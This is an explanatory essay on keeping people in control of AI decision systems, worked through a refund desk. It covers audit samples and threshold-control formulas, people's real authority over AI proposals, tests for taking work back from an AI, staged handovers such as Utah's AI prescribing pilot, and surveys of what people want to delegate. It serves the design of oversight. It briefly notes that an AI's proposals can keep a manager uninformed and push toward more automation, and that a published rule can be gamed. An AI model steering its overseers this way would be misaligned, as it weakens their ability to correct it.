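The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found this problem in recruitment. Employers told it that hiring managers reviewed applicants' scores and chose manually who went forward, but they couldn't consistently show how they had prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at lower-scoring candidates, so those candidates were in effect rejected on their scores alone.

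*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs can't reveal such failures, because they record inputs, outputs, times and model versions but not how people oversaw the system. A refund desk could also record the exact proposal the manager saw, the alternatives it included, which sample claims the manager opened and how long the review took. If the manager approved a rule in 40 seconds without opening a claim, the auditor has good evidence of a poor review. A two-hour review is weaker evidence of a good one, since the manager may have left the page open without reading it. Planted proposals test the manager's judgment more directly.

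Checking a sample also doesn't turn the unchecked decisions into human ones. Draft British guidance, as summarized by the law firm Burges Salmon, requires meaningful human involvement in every decision an organization makes about a person, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't meet that standard. They can show how accurate the AI is, but a company can't cite them as proof that a person considered each refund.

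### Errors that nobody sees

When reviewers decide a request, the desk can compare their answer with the AI's. An error the AI makes when deciding alone often goes unrecorded, because a customer who wrongly receives money has little reason to report it. Because of this *missing-outcome problem*, a log can show a low error rate on requests the AI decided alone only because nobody checked them.

Customer feedback fills only part of the gap. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 customer service chats on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace, only 17% of which were rated. Customers who rate a chat may also differ from those who don't.

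The remedy is an audit sample, in which people check randomly chosen requests that the router left to the AI. Suppose the desk checks 50 of the 1,500 weekly requests scored at 0.95 and raises an alarm if it finds six or more errors.

| Actual error rate | Chance that the alarm sounds in a given week |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 20% | 95% |

At the expected 5% error rate, the desk would have about two false alarms a year. In the earlier drift case, where the error rate rose to 20% without changing the queue, the desk would very probably have caught the problem in the first week. A rise to 10% is harder to catch, but the desk would have an 86% chance of at least one alarm within four weeks. The sample costs $200 a week, while the drift to 20% cost $9,000 a week.

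The same sample is too small for the 6,000 requests scored at 0.99. If their error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the desk makes 240 extra errors a week, which cost $9,600. With 50 checks a week and an alarm at three errors, the desk would notice the rise in only 46% of weeks. With 200 checks and an alarm at six errors, it would notice in 94% of weeks, and false alarms would occur in under 2% of normal weeks.

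Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use a standard formula for dividing checks among groups. Each group's share is proportional to

√(w × A / c),

where w is the importance of an accurate estimate for the group, A is the variation that remains after using the AI's prediction, and c is the cost of a check. To estimate the total number of errors in the two groups left to the AI, the refund desk would split 250 checks into about 160 for the 0.99 group and 90 for the 0.95 group. Getting the split exactly right may not matter much. In a real survey with 68 questions, Ye and colleagues' method matched the accuracy of an equal split with at most 4.5% fewer human answers, although the saving reached 22.7% in simulated data.

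Reviewers' own mistakes matter more. If a reviewer who is right 97% of the time checks requests on which the AI is right 95% of the time, the two will disagree on about 7.7% of them. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would raise the weekly chance of a false alarm from 4% to about 18%. In the 0.99 group, the reviewer would be wrong in three out of four disagreements. A senior colleague should therefore recheck the disagreements, which come to only about four of the 50 requests.

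Random checks can also control the threshold. In a method from Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people check every item scored below the threshold and a small random share γ of the others. The goal is for a fixed share α of the AI's errors to escape checking. Each time a check finds an error, the threshold changes by

η × (1 − π − α) / π,

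where η sets the size of the steps and π is the item's chance of a check, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it. Under the 0.87 rule, about 16% of the refund AI's errors escape review, so an α of 0.15 would keep things roughly as they are. If γ is 0.05, an error found above the threshold raises it by 16η, while an error found below lowers it by 0.15η. The upward step is large because each error found by a 5% check stands for about 20 errors in the whole group. This is why the log has to include each request's chance of a check.

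Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of escaped errors differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of AI errors. With η at 0.01 and 835 errors a week, the gap is at most 14 percentage points after one week and 1.4 after ten. The proof makes no assumptions about which items arrive, but it assumes the person checking is always right. The method also doesn't limit the number of reviews, so in a bad week it could require more than the team can do.

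### Comparing allocations afterwards

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* explains what a company can learn from its logs about whether escalation helped. If the desk saved the AI's answers on escalated requests and knows the correct decisions, it can compare the AI's accuracy with the reviewers' directly. On the 1,500 requests scored at 0.80, reviewers would be right on 1,455 and the AI on 1,200. The reviews therefore prevented a net 255 errors, saving $10,200 for $6,000 of reviewers' time. The desk can't tell from the log whether people would have done better on the requests left to the AI, so it needs the audit sample for that.

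If the desk didn't save the AI's answers, it can still compare claims just below and just above a cutoff, for example those of $480 to $500, which the AI decides, and those of $501 to $520, which people decide. This works only if the claims are otherwise alike. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025), a guide to this method, recommends checking whether other characteristics change abruptly at the cutoff. Even a valid comparison applies only near $500 and reveals little about a $5,000 claim.

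A company can also use saved records to test a new rule before adopting it. *READY or Not* tests a procedure for this on 16 AI systems answering 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence after finishing, so the researchers could replay the saved answers under many confidence thresholds without running the AI again. The target accuracy was 76%. They chose a threshold on half of the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its accuracy reached the target.

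GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 to qualify but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With people reviewing just 10.9% of cases, GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% accuracy, but it did not qualify because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. A threshold that just meets the target on the data used to choose it will therefore often fall short on new cases.

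Replaying the saved records works here because the routing happens after the AI has finished. If an agent can ask for help partway through, a different routing policy changes what the agent does next, so the company has to run the cases again. It also has to rerun them if the model changes. If only the price of a review changes, the company can recalculate from the saved records.

The study's main weakness is that nobody actually reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that people would resolve 90% of them, and they warn that the true rate may depend on which cases a policy escalates. The Alibaba experiment suggests that it does. Workers who took over from the AI preserved service quality when the problem was technical, but they were less effective and sent fewer messages when the system escalated because the customer was already frustrated. Alibaba randomly assigned which workers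 used the AI, but not which customers became frustrated, so some of the difference may come from customers who would have been hard to satisfy anyway.

*READY or Not* partly addresses this by calculating the lowest review accuracy at which each policy would still qualify. The minimum is 68% for Claude Sonnet 5 but 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a small shortfall in review accuracy would disqualify the second system. At the refund desk, a replay that assumes reviewers are right 97% of the time puts the weekly cost of the 0.87 rule at $18,400. If they are right on only 90% of the requests they actually receive, the cost is $25,400.

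### Gaming a published rule

A rule that auditors can read easily may also be easy to exploit. A customer who knows about the $500 limit can split a $900 claim into two claims of $450. The company can prevent this by applying the limit to a customer's total refunds over 30 days, although someone with several accounts could still get around it.

Random checks are harder to avoid. If people check 5% of claims below the limit, they have about a 10% chance of checking at least one part of a claim split in two, and about a 40% chance if it is split into ten. Gibbs and colleagues' guarantee holds even if customers adapt to past checks, because they can't predict the next one. But the guarantee limits the share of errors that escape, not their value, so a few large frauds could still be expensive.

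The company can also give auditors the exact rule while telling customers only that it reviews large or unusual claims. This makes the rule harder to game, but customers may still discover the limit by trial and error. They can also use trial and error on a learned router or an AI that has no published rule. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the formality of an applicant's writing could affect models' decisions, so a customer might benefit from rewording a claim without knowing why.

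With a written limit, the auditor at least knows to look just below it. If claims between $450 and $500 rise from the usual 40 a week to 90, the auditor can check them for shared addresses, order numbers or bank accounts. The same jump would invalidate a comparison of claims on either side of $500, so the auditor should look for it before using that comparison to judge the rule.

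## Keeping people able to change the division of labor

An audit that finds the wrong requests going to the AI helps only if somebody can then move them. At the refund desk, the AI decides 8,000 of the 10,000 weekly requests, and the manager has the right to rewrite the rule today and give them all to people. But the team's five reviewers only have time for the 2,000 they already handle. Reviewing the other 8,000 would take 800 more hours a week, or 20 more full-time reviewers. Until the company hires them, the team could not keep up if the manager changed the rule.

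### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its economic model, a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one, and a superior can always overrule the recommendation. If the superior has studied the projects, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, choosing blindly would probably turn out worse than following the recommendation, so she approves it, and the subordinate has real authority without formal authority.

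Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, the superior can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

where B is the value of the project she would choose if she were informed, E is the chance that she becomes informed, e is the chance that the subordinate does, and α is the share of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favorite project.

Suppose an AI always has a proposal ready (e = 1) and its proposals are worth 80% of the best available choice, B. A manager who investigates one proposal in ten gets 0.82B, and one who investigates half gets 0.90B. If the AI improves until its proposals are worth 98% of the best choice, the same extra effort raises the result only from 0.982B to 0.99B. A better AI therefore gives the manager less reason to investigate, and the manager can lose real authority without anyone deciding to take it away. The averages also hide rare,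 very bad proposals, which are the ones a manager most needs to catch.

Overload and urgency have the same effect in the model. A superior with many subordinates has less time for each one's proposals, and a superior with a short deadline reviews proposals less carefully before approving them. This is theory about human organizations, and Aghion and Tirole say that systematic evidence is hard to collect because real authority is hard to measure. In the model, a superior who gives up control benefits because subordinates work harder on their proposals when they don't expect to be overruled. That benefit probably doesn't carry over to software. A refund router works the same way whether or not a manager might overrule it, so the company gains less by giving up control.

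The model also covers *contingent delegation*, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can reverse the decision later at a cost. She reverses it only when the loss from letting it stand is larger than that cost. Suppose the refund company would have to spend $30,000 to recruit and train four more reviewers. In the earlier drift case, where the AI's accuracy on 1,500 weekly requests fell from 95% to 80%, reviewing those requests would save $4,200 a week, so the company would recover the $30,000 in about seven weeks. If accuracy had fallen only to 86%, the reviews would save $600 a week and the company would need 50 weeks. A sensible manager might leave the requests with the AI, even though people would handle them more cheaply. Several such losses could add up to a large one even if each is too small to justify hiring.

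Some models of automation don't allow people to take work back. Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* that the division of work between people and machines settles into a stable state. But they assume that machines never get worse at any task and that each task passes to a machine at most once. The first assumption fails in the drift case, where a machine does get worse at a task, and the second prevents the model from returning that task to a person.

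### Four tests

A company can find out whether its people could change the division in practice by running four tests.

| Test | How to check | How the refund desk could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A named person owns the rule | Ask several people who can change the threshold today | The manager answers for refunds, but only the engineers can open the settings |
| The owner sees evidence against the rule | Ask the owner how accurate the AI's own decisions were last month | The weekly report covers only costs and queue length |
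| Staff exist to take the work back | Count the trained reviewers' free hours next week | All five reviewers are fully booked |
| A change takes effect at once | Move one small class of requests to people and time it | The change waits for the monthly software release |

Passing three of the four isn't enough. An owner who sees no evidence has no reason to act, and one who has good evidence but no spare staff may gain nothing from it, as in the drift case.

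The test of speed applies only to taking work away from the AI, since giving it more can wait for approval.

The company can pass the staffing test without 20 idle reviewers, because it will rarely want all the work back at the same time. It could train four people in other departments and have each spend two hours a week on refunds. At $40 an hour, this would cost $320 a week, or about $16,600 a year. If hiring takes eight weeks, the drift case would cost $33,600 before new reviewers could start. The reserve would pay for itself if a drift that large happened more than about once every two years. This estimate leaves out the cost of the initial training and the value of the refunds they review for practice. It also depends on the other departments being able to spare 150 hours a week in an emergency.

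### How the three designs do on the tests

A human-set rule does well on speed, and on ownership if the manager writes a name and date beside the threshold. It is weak on evidence, because nothing in a written rule shows that it has gone out of date. A $500 limit can stay in force for ten years because nobody has a reason to open the file. With 3% annual inflation, $500 would by then buy what $372 bought at the start, so people would be reviewing refunds of ever smaller real value although nobody had decided that they should. Audit samples can reveal this problem, but only if the owner reads the results.

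The main advantage of AI proposals here is that they regularly give the manager evidence, but the manager sees only what the proposal includes. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's may benefit from keeping the superior uninformed. This matters even if the AI has no aims of its own, because a supplier that charges for each automated request earns more if its system proposes more automation. The manager therefore needs some evidence from people who have no stake in the proposal, such as the senior colleagues who recheck audit samples. The manager also needs to be able to change a rule directly, because waiting for the AI to suggest giving work back to people would fail the test of speed.

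Automatic routing can respond very quickly to a new goal. If the company decides that a wrong refund costs $80, and its router takes that cost as an input, every cutoff changes before the next request arrives. A company with 30 written thresholds would have to recalculate all 30. But engineers would have to retrain some routers, such as Mozannar and Sontag's, whose training loss includes the cost of asking a person.

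Knowing what to change is the harder problem. If the manager wants people to handle all claims about faulty car seats, they can add a line to a written policy, but a learned router may have no setting for car seats. After two years of automatic routing, the manager may not know how many of these claims the AI decides, and the reviewers who knew what to look for may have left. The company can reduce the problem by putting a few written rules in front of the router, as Claude Code does with its users' rules. An outdated rule is still easier to fix than a router nobody understands, because someone can read the rule and ask where its number came from.

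None of the designs helps with the staffing test. If the company cuts its team whenever the AI takes over a class of requests, it will have trouble returning those requests to people, whoever sets the rule.

### Experiments on who switches the automation

Human-factors researchers have tested whether the person (*adaptable* automation) or the system (*adaptive* automation) should decide when to switch tasks between them. These experiments study minute-to-minute control, so they are only indirect evidence about revising a policy, but they do measure how much effort it takes a person to manage the switching.

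That effort can be considerable. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues) describes two experiments in which students did three flight-like tasks at once: watching gauges, keeping fuel tanks at a set level, and using a joystick to hold a moving circle on a target. A computer could take over the joystick task. In one experiment, the student's brain activity triggered the switch. In the other, the student pressed a key to get ten seconds of automation. Half of the students in each experiment were controls, who received the same switches as a partner but could not influence them. The analysis covered 36 people per experiment.

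Students who pressed the key did worse on the fuel task than controls who got the same automation on the same schedule without asking for it, with an average error score of 183 compared with 128. They also rated their workload higher, at 73 compared with 61. The difference between the groups probably comes from having to decide when to use the automation. Switching by brain activity did not significantly improve performance over its own control group. Performance did not differ significantly between the two methods, but workload was 20.3% lower when the system did the switching. This comparison is weaker because the methods were tested in separate experiments.

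Other results are more favorable to letting people do the switching. In one study, 36 people ran a simulated industrial process for four hours, partly in noise. Some switched the automation themselves, while for others the system switched it after certain events or in response to their performance. No method led to clearly better performance than the others, but switching based on performance caused the most workload, fatigue and anxiety. People who did their own switching managed the process more actively and felt more confident.

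A system can also suggest a switch and leave the decision to the person, which resembles an AI proposal. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) tested this with 40 people on an air traffic control task. The computer used a second task to estimate how busy each person was. In one trial it suggested changes to the automation, and in another it imposed them. During the automated periods, people did better on the main task when the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected that having to accept suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this.

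*Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) found advantages both in letting people decide when a computer takes over a task and in letting the computer decide. Students controlled the water level in two reservoirs while watching gauges that a computer could take over. In the first experiment, with 17 students, those who did all the switching themselves dealt with 86% of the critical gauge readings. The best computer-switched arrangement reached 95%, probably because the computer handled the gauges for more of the time. But students who did their own switching rarely lost track of who was handling the gauges, responding by mistake on 1.4% of automated screen updates, compared with about 6% to 9% when the computer switched. In a second experiment with 18 students, the computer signaled when to switch and the student made the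 change, which reduced these mistakes.

The first experiment also measured how readily people take work back. In two of the arrangements, the computer took over the gauges when a student's performance slipped, using the same criteria in both. In one, the student had to reclaim the gauges, and in the other, the computer handed them back. Students who had to reclaim the gauges could do so instantly by pressing a key, and they had an incentive to do it promptly because they earned no points for gauges while the computer handled them. They still left the gauges with the computer for an average of 53 screen updates, compared with 30 when the computer handed them back.

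In a newer experiment, reported in *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, 27 people each assembled four gearboxes with a real robot arm.

| | Fixed speed | Robot adjusts its speed | Person adjusts the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Average time per gearbox | 446 seconds | 320 seconds | 381 seconds |
| Absorption in the work (average rating) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
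| Demands of the task (average rating) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) also reports that people who could set the robot's speed felt more autonomous than those who worked at a fixed speed. They found the task more demanding, but most of that difference had disappeared by the fourth gearbox, so holding the switch may take less effort with practice. The times are a poor basis for choosing a design because the fixed-speed robot ran at 65% of its maximum, while the others could go faster. One group had only six people, and the study varied how fast the robot moved, not who did each step. It found that neither of the two flexible designs was consistently better.

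These results are a reason not to have the refund manager switch requests between people and the AI all day. Constant switching would take attention from other work, and the experiments give little reason to expect that it would reduce errors. Revising a policy every few months takes much less attention. But the participants in these experiments took back tasks they had done minutes earlier, while a refund team might have to take back work it hasn't done for a year.

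### Handing work over in stages

A company can test its ability to take work back while it still has the staff, by handing the work over gradually. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

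1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after the fact.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the pilot starts with the superior's prior approval and moves to contingent delegation. A physician can still stop a treatment in the second stage, but the patient may already have started it.

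The early stages are good at catching common errors but can miss rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one such mistake is only about 10% in the first 100 patients and about 39% in the first 500. A mistake this rare would therefore probably first occur after the physicians had stopped looking at every case. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but a more dangerous drug would need longer stages.

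The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the permission to twelve months from the day the service opens and to the service described in the company's proposal. If the parties don't extend the agreement, Nolla loses the legal relief without anyone having to prove that the AI has done badly. The pilot is too new to show whether the physicians will find problems or whether the state would let the permission lapse.

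The refund manager could use the same stages for the proposal to leave missing-parcel claims to the AI, but each stage should have a minimum length, such as four weeks, as well as a minimum number of claims. The desk gets 750 of these claims a week, so it would pass the 500th claim in under a week, before many customers had time to complain.

The manager should also decide in advance what result would send the claims back to people. For missing-parcel claims, the cutoff is 60% accuracy, as before. A check of 100 claims would measure an accuracy of 80% to within about eight points, which is enough to distinguish it from 60%. Without a cutoff, the claims can move from one stage to the next just because time has passed. The company should keep its reviewers until the final stage has run for some months, or it will have nobody to send the claims back to.

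### Defaults, review dates and trial returns

People are slow to change an arrangement, so its default matters a great deal. In Bailey's second experiment, students controlled the circle unless they pressed the key, and most used the automation only about 7% of the time, although some used it for up to 40%. In the assembly study, people who could adjust the robot's speed did so about once on average. In Montgomery's study, once the computer had taken over the gauges, it kept them unless the students took them back, and the students left them with the computer. A default can also return work to people, as when Claude Code goes back to manual prompts after repeated blocks.

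To make someone reconsider each rule, the manager gives every permission an expiry date, after which the AI loses that class of requests unless the owner renews the permission. But if every permission expired on the same day, 8,000 requests a week would go to a team that can review 2,000. The manager could instead have the permission for one small class expire each month. If a class is too large for the team to absorb, its permission could continue past the expiry date with a bigger audit sample, and the finance director would get a warning that nobody has renewed it.

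Renewing a permission can become a habit, so the owner should have to review the evidence first. A single page could give the AI's recent accuracy on that class of requests, the reviewers' accuracy, the weekly cost of each option and the original reason for the rule. If nobody knows the reviewers' accuracy because the reviewers no longer see these requests, the company should send the requests back to them for a trial period.

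In a trial return, people take back a small share of the AI's work for a while and make the decisions themselves. Some evidence suggests that this keeps them alert. As Montgomery reports, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people in a flight simulation who were briefly given back an automated engine-monitoring task later detected more errors in the automated task than people whose task stayed automated throughout.

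Each month, reviewers at the refund desk could take back 100 of the requests scored at 0.95. This trial would measure the reviewers' accuracy, how long they take and how quickly the router follows the new instruction, whereas an audit sample measures the AI's accuracy. It would cost $320 a month if reviewers worked extra hours at their normal pay, or $600 if they instead dropped 100 reviews of requests scored at 0.80. If the manager can't find the ten hours, the desk has failed the staffing test, and it is better to learn that from a trial than during a real drift.

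The main objection to trial returns is that some customers may get worse decisions. For requests scored at 0.95, reviewers who are right 97% of the time would do slightly better than the AI. For missing-parcel claims, they would make about ten more mistakes per 100 than the AI. In medicine, extra mistakes could be a good reason to refuse a trial return. If the company refuses one, it can have people decide the same cases in parallel while the AI's decisions stand. This keeps the reviewers in practice and measures their accuracy without exposing anyone to their errors, though it doesn't test whether the company can really switch the work back.

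### What people want to keep

The right arrangement also depends on how much control people want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life and work, by how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

| Share of the task for the AI | Responses |
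|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

The answers varied a lot by area. People wanted no AI involvement in 31.8% of responses about mental health and emotional support, compared with 9.7% for learning. They wanted the AI to do everything in 25.3% of responses about communication, compared with 10.0% for mental health. On a five-point scale, they trusted human workers (3.41) and teams of people and AI (3.43) about equally, and AI agents alone somewhat less (3.02).

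People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than people who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for trust and other factors. The difference was small (0.16 points on a five-point scale), and the survey can't show whether using AI changed people's minds or whether people who already liked the idea were more likely to try it. If using AI changes people's minds, a company that asks its staff only after giving their work to AI may find less demand for taking it back.

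Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final say. One respondent wanted an AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". However, people explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control in only 8.8% of the written answers, while they asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action in 48.0%. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so many people may have wanted a final say without mentioning it. The sample also leaned toward people who like AI, with 61.9% reporting a positive attitude.

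Like Lubars and Tan's earlier survey, this one covered how to divide a task but not who should be able to change the division later. People's preferences on these two questions can differ. For example, someone might let an AI book every appointment without approval, as long as they can stop it if it starts booking the wrong ones.
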